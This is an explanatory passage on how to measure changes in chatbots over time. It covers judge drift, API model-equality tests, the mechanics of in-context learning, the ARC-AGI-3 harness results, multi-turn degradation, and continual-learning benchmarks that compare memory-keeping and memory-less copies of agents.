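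Chen, Zheng and Zhu propose that people judge a chatbot against all the AI they have come across, so their standard rises as AI improves. The average model on the site in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against the average model of May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end. The explanation fits these figures, but the data don't record which other systems each voter had used. The data also can't show whether a voter demands more or reads more closely and spots more flaws.

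A tester can measure drift in the judges' standards and subtract it from the change in a chatbot's scores. To do this, she has the judges score the chatbot alongside a frozen reference, a model version known not to change. Suppose they accept 80% of the chatbot's replies in March and 72% in September, while their acceptance of the reference's replies falls from 70% to 63%. Subtracting the reference's seven-point drop from the chatbot's eight-point drop leaves one percentage point to explain.

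Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this correction on eighteen models with many votes. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that drift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. The average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Seventeen of the eighteen models had seemed to be getting significantly worse before the correction; afterwards three still did, and one seemed to be getting better. The correction works well on average, but a tester who relies on a single reference could still be misled about a particular chatbot. She can avoid part of the problem by saving the replies from every date and having people score them all in one sitting, in random order and without the dates.

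### Testing whether an API still serves the same model

A dated model version is useful as a frozen reference only if it does not change, and an outsider cannot inspect its weights to check. OpenAI has attached a code called a system fingerprint to replies from some of its interfaces, to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt to six model names, four of them dated. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and no single code accounted for more than 18.8% of any model's replies. OpenAI doesn't document precisely what the code covers, so these results show that the server configuration changed, but they are not evidence that the weights did.

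The most secure reference is a model the tester downloads and runs on her own computer, with the software also held fixed. If she can reach a model only through an API, she can compare samples of its output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the standard method. The tester collects replies to a set of prompts from a source she trusts and from the API she doubts, then tests whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. To check for change over time, she can use replies she saved earlier from the same API as the trusted sample.

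The comparison needs a measure of distance between two collections of text. Gao and colleagues count how many positions in two replies to the same prompt hold the same token (a word or fragment of one). Call this count k. The distance between sources P and Q is then

average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × (average k between P and Q)

If the sources are the same, a reply from one should resemble replies from the other as much as it resembles replies from its own source, and the distance should be about zero. Any real sample will still show some distance by chance. To find out how much, the tester can pool all the replies, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the sources differ.

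This test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as watermarking and compressing the weights to save money, using 25 prompts and about ten replies to each. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from Meta's published weights. At the 5% significance level, the test would flag only one or two of the 31 by chance. It also detected further training on computer code when the prompts came from Wikipedia, so a tester doesn't have to guess which subject an update has affected.

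Later methods use fewer resources or catch smaller changes. *DiFR* (2025) describes the rank-based uniformity test, also from 2025, which takes one reply per prompt from the API and about a hundred from a copy of the model that the tester runs. The test then checks where the API's chosen tokens rank in the copy's probabilities. If the models match, the ranks should be evenly spread. Because the tester needs a copy, the test only works for models whose weights are available. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses probabilities that some services, but not most, return with their text.

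Chauvin and colleagues detect changes to a model using only the text of its replies. They search for prompts on which the model's two highest-scoring first tokens are almost tied. At a temperature of zero, a tiny change in the weights can break such a tie, so a prompt that used to draw two different answers now draws only one. With five of these prompts and three replies to each, their method scored 0.90 at distinguishing altered models from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version of Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.61 at the same cost. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider's public log confirmed that it had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

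The test by Miao and colleagues uses the multiple-choice questions described above. It uses a chi-squared test to compare how often the chatbot picks each option with the frequencies in a stored record of 1,000 replies per question, then combines the results for five questions into one verdict. With 250 requests, costing less than five US cents in total, the verdict was correct more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models that the researchers examined closely. The trials covered sixteen models current in September 2026.

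All of these tests check for a difference in output, and none can identify its cause. A new system prompt or a saved note that the software adds to the context may change the output just as new weights do. The tester should therefore run the tests through an API with no stored memory. Finding no change there doesn't fully rule out a change in the chat app, which may use another version of the model. Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT ran a custom GPT-4o that had received five major updates since its launch. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test questions and send them to the old model.

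If a chatbot has adapted to one user, the change should appear in that user's account but not in a new account tested on the same day. Other causes of an apparent change produce different patterns.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer update | A sudden change that also appears in new accounts, perhaps not all at once | Ask the same questions from several new accounts; test a dated version through the API |
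| Random sampling | Ups and downs that shrink as the number of attempts grows | Make many attempts on each date, spread over the day |
| Serving fault | Some bad replies among normal ones, in other people's accounts too, until engineers repair the fault | Repeat the test at other times and from other accounts; look for the company's incident reports |
| New hidden instructions | A sudden change in the app that is missing from the API | Use the API with a fixed system prompt |
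| New habits in the user's prompts | A difference that vanishes when she resends her old prompts | Use probes with the same wording in an empty chat |
| Changed judges | Lower marks for old replies and unchanged models as well, with steadier preferences between replies | Score replies from all dates together without showing the dates; include frozen references |

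## Learning within one conversation

The user's correction of the chatbot's dates changed twenty replies through the context alone. A chatbot can also pick up an unfamiliar rule from a few examples in its context. However, a long conversation can make its answers worse.

### How earlier text changes the next word

The software splits the context into tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, in which every position takes in information from the positions before it, followed by a small network that processes each position separately. After the last block, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

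Earlier text enters the calculation through attention. The weights turn each token's vector into three more, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what sort of information is relevant at the current position, the key encodes what sort an earlier token holds, and the value is the information itself. In a simplified form called linear attention, the output for token x after context C is

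A(C, x) = v(x) + Σ (q(x) · k(i)) × v(i)

The sum runs over every token i in the context, and q(x) · k(i) is large when the query matches that token's key. Most chatbots use a version that rescales the matches to add up to 1. In both versions, the model's weights determine how to compute queries, keys and values, while the context determines what goes into the sum. Each sentence added to the context adds terms to the sum. For example, when the model is about to write the date 4 July, an earlier "put the day first" adds terms that make "4/7" more probable. Feedback such as "that's wrong" also influences what the model writes next by adding terms.

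A small calculation shows how examples can produce the right answer. Suppose the hidden rule is "multiply by 3", the context gives the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and the question is 4. In a toy model, let the query be the new number, each key 0.2 times an example's input, and each value that example's output, with nothing added by the question itself. Attention then gives

(4 × 0.2 × 1) × 3 + (4 × 0.2 × 2) × 6 = 2.4 + 9.6 = 12

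With only the first example, the answer would be 2.4. The factor of 0.2 fits these two examples exactly, but a real model would have to learn suitable weights in training. Training would favour such weights because text is full of lists, tables and repeated patterns in which earlier entries help to predict later ones.

### Whether context acts like a weight update

Ordinary training gives the same answer of 12. Start with a model that multiplies its input by a weight w, with w = 0. One step of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, with a step size of 0.2, changes w to

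0 + 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3

and 3 × 4 is 12. So reading the two examples had the same effect as training on them. Researchers had already found this equivalence in simplified models when Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, extended part of it to any kind of attention layer.

Their argument is short. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output without the context and A(C, x) its output with it, and call the difference δ. The next thing the model does is multiply this output by a matrix of weights, W. Someone could delete the context and get the same result by adding this to W:

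ΔW = (W δ) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

This works because (W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + W δ = W A(C, x). The update is another way to describe the same arithmetic. The computer never carries it out, and the description no longer applies once the context is gone.

The equation is proved. Dherin and colleagues also tested it in a ten-layer model trained on linear regression (fitting straight-line relationships to numbers), and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. When they trained a copy of a model on the examples in the ordinary way, its error fell much as the original model's did when it only read them, and the real and implied weight changes pointed in similar directions. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory to other positions in the text and other blocks, but it too checks the result on linear regression and leaves models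 trained on language to future work.

This equivalence is a weaker explanation of what chatbots learn than it sounds. Dherin and colleagues note that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained model that can't learn from examples. The implied update also differs from one token to the next, so no single set of new weights exactly reproduces the model as it is after reading a given context. Dherin and colleagues could only approximate such a set.

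Another account says that the examples help the model recognise a task it already knows. Xie and colleagues proposed a version of it in 2022, based on Bayesian inference, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence:

p(answer | examples, question) = Σ p(answer | task, question) × p(task | examples)

The sum is over the tasks that the model learned in training, and the examples only shift the probabilities among them. In support of this, Min and colleagues (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely reduced accuracy on various familiar classification tasks. The examples seem to have conveyed the format and the kind of task more than the right answers. But recognising a familiar task can't explain everything, because Wei and colleagues later reported that when they reversed the labels, for instance by calling hostile reviews positive, large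 models tended to follow the reversed examples while small ones kept using the usual labels.

The accounts are compatible, since a model could recognise a task through the arithmetic that Dherin and colleagues describe. For someone testing a chatbot, it is more practical to ask whether the chatbot learned anything from the examples or only used them to select one of its existing abilities.

### Testing with an invented rule

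Take a made-up operation on the whole numbers from 0 to 6:

a ◊ b = the remainder when p × a + q × b + r is divided by 7

The tester picks p, q and r at random, say 3, 5 and 2, and doesn't tell the chatbot. Her examples are 0 ◊ 0 = 2, 1 ◊ 0 = 5 and 0 ◊ 1 = 0. The first example shows that r is 2. The second result is 3 higher than the first, so p is 3. The third is 2 lower than the first, and subtracting 2 is the same as adding 5 when the numbers wrap round at 7, so q is 5. Therefore 2 ◊ 3 is the remainder when 6 + 15 + 2 = 23 is divided by 7, which is 2.

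The chart below shows the expected accuracy of three perfect reasoners, calculated for randomly drawn examples and questions that the examples don't already answer. All three know the general form of the rule. For the first, p, q and r are all new. The second saw rules with p = 3 and q = 5 in training, so only r is new. The third has seen this exact rule under this symbol. Each block represents about five percentage points.

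| Examples | All of the rule is new | Only r is new | Nothing is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ███ 14% | ███ 14% | ████████████████████ 100% |
| 1 | ███ 14% | ████████████████████ 100% | ████████████████████ 100% |
| 2 | █████ 23% | ████████████████████ 100% | ████████████████████ 100% |
| 3 | ██████████████████ 92% | ████████████████████ 100% | ████████████████████ 100% |
| 4 | ████████████████████ 99% | ████████████████████ 100% | ████████████████████ 100% |

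A tester would easily catch the third reasoner by asking a question before giving any examples. The second is harder to catch because it starts at chance, like a real beginner, and then appears to learn faster than anyone could. Most of that learning took place before release, so the test needs a rule that was absent from training. With p, q and r drawn at random, no reasoner can average better than 14% on new questions after one example, so a higher score suggests that the reasoner already had part of the answer.

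The tester should therefore draw the rules after the model's release, use many of them, and open a new chat for each. She should also run some chats with the answers shuffled among the examples. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model is not getting the rule from the examples. Whether a rule is absent from training is always a matter of degree, though. The chatbot has certainly seen multiplication and remainders before, and only has to learn one particular combination of them here.

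### ARC-AGI-3

In the ◊ test, the tester supplies the examples, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, the system under test has to find its own. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and on each turn the system can press one of a few keys or select a cell. It receives no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The first level is easy and shows how the game responds. Later levels combine what the system could learn from earlier ones, so a system that forgets what it found on level two will struggle on level five.

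The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains why the games had to be new. Earlier ARC puzzles represented the colours in a grid as digits. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the model's written reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The Foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. For ARC-AGI-3, it keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them unlike the 25 public ones. It also avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation included only games that at least two of them finished completely.

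Scoring depends on how many actions a system needs, because someone who understands a game wastes few moves. If a typical successful human completes a level in h actions and the system takes a, the level's score is

(h / a)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the human figure. Taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A total of 50% can therefore mean that a system solved half the material efficiently or nearly all of it clumsily.

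In the release scores, as revised in April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 0.20%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. These scores come from the 55 private games used to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model kept dense notes as it played, in its own shorthand for objects, rules and planned moves. This is fairly elaborate in-context learning, since the notes record rules the model had worked out during the game.

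On the same day, ARC Prize reported a score of 99.9% for the same model on the same games. The score differed because this run used a different harness, the software that passes text between the model and the game. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward whichever notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses older material when a conversation gets long, a process called compaction.

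The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, but this hardly explains the gap between them. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With reasoning set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Changing what was kept between turns raised the score more than changing how much the model reasoned. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the same effect in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol.

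So most of what Astra lacked under the Standard harness was access to its own earlier work, since it could evidently figure out the games. The 99.9% score measures the model together with its context management, so it isn't comparable with another model's Standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

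Which score is better depends on the question. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general human-level intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. For testing a chatbot as people use it, the provider's arrangement is closer to the real product, but outsiders can't read the hidden reasoning, so they can see that the system played well but not what it learned.

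Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels when it used the adapter at the maximum setting, which is strong evidence that such models can learn unfamiliar rules within a session. However, the games may have been less unfamiliar to Astra than they appear. The Foundation warns in its paper that a company could raise its score by training on large numbers of similar artificial games, and outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data to rule this out. ARC Prize also notes that the games are closed and predictable, unlike most of the world.

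The newest results are from December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report, gives a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, again with a provider adapter. The best entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose winning programs are open source and can run offline, scored 72.56%.

### Facts that change as the text arrives

The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same while the system learns them, but facts in a conversation often change. A user who is moving house may mention three different moving dates in one afternoon, and the chatbot has to use the latest. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called OAKS. The test feeds a model a long text in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and asks the same questions after every piece. The correct answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average.

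One part of OAKS uses artificial stories of about 128,000 tokens each, with 1,200 questions. The other uses 39 novels, with 870 multiple-choice questions checked by people familiar with the books. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 39.4% on the artificial stories and 57.5% on the novels. Gemini 3 Pro did best on the stories, at 66.3%, and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the novels, at 76.7%. Scores on the novels may be inflated because the models could have read them in training, so Kim and colleagues based most of their detailed analysis on the artificial stories.

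Accuracy was lower on questions whose answers changed more often. On the stories, it was 42.2% for the questions with the fewest changes and 33.3% for those with the most. Accuracy also fell as the text went on, especially in the stories, where the relevant fact usually appears only once. Retrieving relevant passages instead of supplying the whole text made little difference to accuracy on average.

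When the correct answer changed, the models that Kim and colleagues analysed closely switched to the new one 38% of the time and kept a wrong answer 21% of the time. When it had not changed, they still switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time. Kim and colleagues attribute this to distraction by the surrounding text. Some of it may be chance, because most of the tests ran at a temperature of 0.7, which adds randomness to the answers. Letting a model reason before answering reduced the number of changes it missed, but its answers remained unstable. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the measure of changes missed altogether fell from 22.3% to 7.0%, while the measure of correct answers later lost rose from 28.3% to 31.8%.

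A tester who sees a chatbot change its answer after new information should also check the answers that ought to have stayed the same. Otherwise, a chatbot that changes its answers all the time will look like one that adapts well.

### How long conversations go wrong

In OAKS, the model answers each question from the story alone, without seeing its earlier answers. In a real chat, those answers stay in the context and affect later ones. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured how much this hurts performance by taking tasks that models usually do well and revealing them one piece at a time.

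One of their problems concerns a boy who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. Given all of this in one message, a model can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the problem is split across several messages, the melting may be mentioned last. By then the model may have answered "three hours", and that mistake stays in the conversation along with any explanation it gave.

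Another language model played the user, revealing at most one piece of information per turn. Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models through 600 tasks in programming, arithmetic, writing and summarising, ten times for each arrangement, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. They reported average performance of about 90% when the model got the whole task at once and 65% when it came in pieces. Giving all the pieces in one message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so rewording the task wasn't the main cause of the drop. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task over just two turns was enough to cause problems.

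Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi compared each model's better runs of a task (the 90th percentile) with its worse ones (the 10th). The better runs scored 16% lower on average when the task came in pieces, but the gap between better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models often answered before they had enough information, guessed the rest, and then built on those guesses. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, so they were most likely to miss instructions from the middle of a conversation.

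Repeating the user's earlier messages recovered only part of the score lost when a task was split across turns. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the whole task at once and 59.1% when it received the task in pieces. Repeating all the earlier messages at each turn raised the score to 65.3%, and repeating them once at the end raised it to 76.6%. With the temperature lowered to zero, better and worse runs still differed by around 30 points.

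These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The simulated user also gave out unrealistically little information at a time, although Laban and Hayashi argue that real conversations are probably harder, because people wander off the subject or never supply a missing detail. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a long context might lock a system into one of several patterns of behaviour. That would fit the wide gap between runs, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

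A chatbot's conduct can also drift during a conversation. One instructed to be formal, or to play a patient tutor, may be doing so less after an hour. In 2024, Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and found that the models, which included GPT-3.5, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. They suggested that attention was partly responsible. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so an instruction shares that total with everything said since. If every token got an equal share, a 50-token instruction would get 10% of the total in a context of 500 tokens and 0.1% in one of 50,000. Real models don't divide attention equally, and training can teach them to give more of it to instructions, but later text still takes some of the total.

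Both the length and the content of a conversation can affect a chatbot's behaviour. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues found that models often slipped out of their usual assistant persona when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. To separate the effect of content from that of length, a tester can run equally long conversations on neutral subjects and put the same probes at the same points in both sets.

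### When the session ends

These changes disappear when the context is cleared, unless the product has saved something. If the tester opens a new chat and asks for 2 ◊ 3 with no examples, accuracy should fall back to 14%. A model that has mastered an ARC-AGI-3 game has to learn it again if the software discards its notes.

Starting a new chat also removes the harmful effects of the old one. A chatbot that got lost in a task or drifted out of its role has no memory of it in the new chat, so a user will probably do better by putting all her requirements into the first message of a new chat than by arguing with the chatbot in the old one.

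## Measuring learning against a copy without memory

Suppose a company gives a chatbot similar work every day and lets it keep notes. The chatbot solves 60% of its tasks in the first week and 75% in the tenth. It may have learned from the work, or the later tasks may have been easier. A chatbot that solved 90% from the first day may have been that good when it was released. To find out what experience added, a tester can run a second copy of the chatbot on the same tasks and, after each task, erase everything it has kept.

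### How scores mislead

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested an agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, on large sets of web-browsing tasks. The basic version had no memory. On two of the three sets whose results they plotted in the usual order, its success rate began at about 75% and fell below 40% after roughly the 150th task. The agent stayed the same throughout, but the people who wrote the tasks seem to have started with easy ones. If the same tasks had been given in reverse order, the success rate would have risen even though the agent could not learn.

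A better model can also be mistaken for a better learner. ReasoningBank, a memory method from 2025, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate on 684 of these tasks from 46.7% to 53.9%. Ye and colleagues' agent, which used the newer GPT-5-mini with improved software around it, scored 55.3% without any memory.

A nearly flat score can also be misleading. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work does not. Each system played each game five or ten times in a row. When the model Kimi K3 kept no memory between attempts, it averaged 31.9 points, and its late attempts scored only 0.3 points higher than its early ones. With EvoTest, which rewrites the model's instructions after each attempt, it averaged 48.0 points, but its late attempts still scored only 1.8 points higher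 than its early ones.

The EvoTest version's trend suggests it barely learned, but it scored 16 points more than the version without memory. It may have learned most of what it needed from the first attempt, or EvoTest's extra machinery may help even without experience. The comparison cannot distinguish these explanations, because the version without memory also lacked that machinery. A proper control is the same system with only its experience removed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends giving both copies the same model, tasks, amount of context and computing budget.

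### Why ordinary benchmarks can't be chained

A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and a model normally starts each task with no memory of the others. Giving the tasks one after another to a system that remembers them would seem an easy way to test learning. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who leads *Continual Learning Bench*, said in August 2026 that people had asked him about this idea more than anything else.

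His answer was that benchmark tasks are independent by design. His example was the AIME, an American mathematics competition, where solving the first problem does little to help with the second. Independence is useful for measuring ability because the average then doesn't depend on the order of the problems. But if a system fails to improve over a series of such problems, it may be unable to learn, or there may have been nothing to learn. If it does well, its training is enough to explain the good score.

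Even when a test's tasks build on one another, measuring learning requires a copy without memory to attempt them too. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) consists of 120 professional jobs, each with five levels that build on one another. The best of 17 systems passed 47.67% of the 600 levels, even with feedback and a second try at each level it failed. Every system kept what it had learned from one job to the next, and none was compared with a copy that started each job afresh, so the result doesn't show how much of that 47.67% came from experience. The paper acknowledges that measuring this would require a matched run with resets.

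### What the tasks have in common

*Continual Learning Bench* defines a task as a sequence of related problems and includes one only if it meets three requirements. A system's first attempts must fall well short of the maximum score, so that there is room to improve. The problems must share hidden structure that is specific to the task and that a model could not have learned in training. Working on the early problems must also produce information, such as error messages or test results, that helps with later ones.

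Two members of the team check each proposed task, then two or three experts in its field judge whether the work is realistic and whether experience should help. *PATH-Bench* (2026) instead uses several models to measure how much one problem helps with another, then arranges the problems in sequence.

The six accepted tasks contain 301 problems.

| Task | Length | What a system can learn | What earns a high score |
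|---|---|---|---|
| Database Exploration | 40 questions | How an unfamiliar database is organised | Correct answers after few queries |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 bug fixes | Where things are in two software projects | Working fixes in few steps |
| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | Reporting the right parts of the radio band |
| Cohort Studies | 20 datasets | How patients' traits affect survival in an invented disease | Better estimates than a plain average |
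| Exploitable Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit |
| Sales Prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | How furniture sales grow in three cities | Accurate forecasts |

The bug fixes come from SWE-bench, an existing benchmark, and are grouped into sequences from the same project within a year. Old items can therefore serve in a learning test if someone selects them for what they share. Cohort Studies only loosely meets the requirement for feedback, because the system gets no feedback on the quality of its estimates and can only compare one study with another.

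Database Exploration is the easiest to follow. The system answers 40 questions about Amazon products and their reviews, and may send the database up to 15 queries before each answer. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. A wrong answer scores 0. A correct one scores

r = 1 − (queries used) / 15

Question 8 requires counting the verified purchases in the electronics data. A system that remembers which table and column to use needs one query and scores 0.93, while one that starts from scratch needs two or three to find them again. It scores 0.80 if it uses three.

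After question 20, the database changes. For example, electronics products get a second column with updated prices, but the old column stays, so a query that used to be correct still runs but returns an outdated price. The system has to work out which of its earlier findings still hold. According to the paper, it must also notice the change without being told, but Asawa's talk on *Continual Learning Bench* describes the model as being told. This difference affects what the scores measure, because noticing a change and adjusting to it are different skills.

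### Gain and normalised gain

For each problem t, the gain is the difference between the scores of the two copies:

g(t) = r(stateful, t) − r(stateless, t)

On question 8, the gain would be 0.93 − 0.80 = 0.13. An unusually hard problem is hard for both copies, so the subtraction largely cancels out its difficulty, along with the ability the model had at the start. To reset the stateless copy, the tester would clear the context, delete the notes or restore the original weights, depending on where the system stores its experience. A system that stores experience in more than one of these places needs more than one kind of reset.

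The six tasks are scored on different scales, so *Continual Learning Bench* also divides the average gain by the most the system could have gained:

normalised gain = (mean r(stateful) − mean r(stateless)) / (r(max) − mean r(stateless))

Suppose a system averages 0.40 without its memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum score is 1.0. It gained 0.15 of a possible 0.60, so its normalised gain is 25%. A stronger system that averages 0.80 without memory and 0.85 with it gained 0.05 of a possible 0.20, which is also 25%. Teachers have used the same measure to compare how much students learn when they start with different levels of knowledge.

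Asawa concedes that gain can make a poor system look good, because such a system has so much room to improve. In Cohort Studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of twelve systems but also the lowest score. It scored −0.78, up from −1.58 without memory. A negative score means that its estimates were worse than using each study's average for every patient. The benchmark therefore reports gain, score and cost together.

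Gain can be negative. *AgentStream* (2026), which uses a similar comparison, interprets a negative result as interference from accumulated experience. In the poker task, five of the twelve systems did worse with memory than without. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) when it started every hand without memory, but an average of 115 when it kept a notepad.

### Results

The tests covered twelve combinations of model and memory. The simplest memory system keeps the whole history in the model's context. The notepad systems have the model rewrite a page of notes as it works. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves those that seem relevant, while ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and Codex are programming agents that condense their history when it gets long. The figures after ± signs are 95% confidence intervals.

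| Memory | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $7.6 |
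| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% (no interval) | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% ± 3.0 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 with its full history came first, but its interval overlaps with Claude Code's, so the order of the top two is uncertain. ACE cost more than three times as much as giving GPT-5.4 its full history and gained less than half as much. Sonnet also gained less with a notepad than with its full history, and the notepad cost slightly more.

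The paper concludes that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0 matched the full history on both gain and cost. Mem0 gained more on the database and the bug fixes, while the full history gained nearly twice as much on the radio scans.

The gains behind these averages also vary widely between tasks. Calculated from the published totals, the normalised gain of Sonnet 4.6 with its full history is 71% on sales, 25% on the database, 24% on the radio scans, 23% on the bug fixes, 7% on the cohort studies and 3% on poker. Without the sales task, its average would be about 16%. In that task, the simulated company throws away its old sales records every year, but a system with memory can keep them. Much of the gain there may therefore come from having more data, which is a useful but modest kind of learning.

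Full histories may work well partly because a summary can preserve a mistake after the evidence against it has gone. Li and colleagues describe a game in which players combine ingredients to make gems. After one combination failed, EvoTest added a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Full histories did better than the other memory methods with Kimi K3, but two of those methods had higher average scores with Claude Opus 5.

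In late November 2026 the public leaderboard of *Continual Learning Bench* still listed the same twelve systems as the paper, but with different averages. Sonnet 4.6 with its full history and Claude Code were tied at 24.1%, while GPT-5.4 scored 22.4% with Mem0 and 18.9% with its full history. The totals for the radio task matched the paper's, so the leaderboard probably combines the tasks differently. Either way, the claim that memory systems score lower than plain history does not hold for Mem0.

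A large gain is not always evidence of self-adaptation. A system that keeps its full history still has the earlier problems in its context, so it is learning within one very long conversation. Mem0's gain is closer to self-adaptation because its memories are in a store that can outlast the conversation.

### Stability and plasticity

A system that learns continually has to keep what is still true (stability) and take in what is new (plasticity). *Continual Learning Bench* splits normalised gain between the two. Each task runs in stages, such as the successive opponents in poker. On the first problem of a new stage, a system has only its earlier experience to draw on, so any gain there counts towards stability. Gains on the remaining problems count towards plasticity:

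stability = (share of problems that open a stage) × (mean gain on those problems) / (r(max) − mean r(stateless))

plasticity = (share of all other problems) × (mean gain on those problems) / (r(max) − mean r(stateless))

The two add up to the normalised gain. Take the system that went from 0.40 to 0.55, and suppose it worked through 20 problems in five stages of four. If its mean gain was 0.03 on the five opening problems and 0.19 on the other fifteen, then

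stability = 0.25 × 0.03 / 0.60 = 1.25%

plasticity = 0.75 × 0.19 / 0.60 = 23.75%

Some systems learn quickly within a stage but carry little of what they learn into the next. GPT-5.4 with its full history and ACE showed this pattern, with almost no stability. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information.

The split is rather crude, because only 3 of the 90 scans in the radio task open a stage. The stability figure therefore depends on very few problems and is bound to be small. One of those three is the first scan in the task, when neither copy has any experience. The poker task tests retention more directly, because two of the opponents come back later and a system with memory should recognise their habits.

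The paper describes a common failure in the logs, in which systems form a false belief early and keep it even when feedback shows that their answers are wrong. Asawa suggested that a system may be more confident in a belief it has written into its notes and find it harder to revise, though he called this intuition.

Systems also overreact to recent feedback. In the sales task, one system concluded that it had been overestimating sales of a king-size bed frame in New York and forecast a flat 228 or so a year. When its overall score then slipped from 0.945 to 0.936, it concluded that it had been too low and raised its forecast for 2039 from 228 to 499, giving the small drop in score more weight than everything it had seen of New York in earlier years.

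In Cohort Studies, a system reached its fifteenth dataset and had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of these groups. The system had seen those variables in earlier studies, but it decided that the groups belonged to some other study and gave all 28 the same estimates. It scored 0.005, about what it would have got by reporting the average. The paper calls this a failure of plasticity, although the system's failure was in not using its older evidence.

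### How much weight the results can bear

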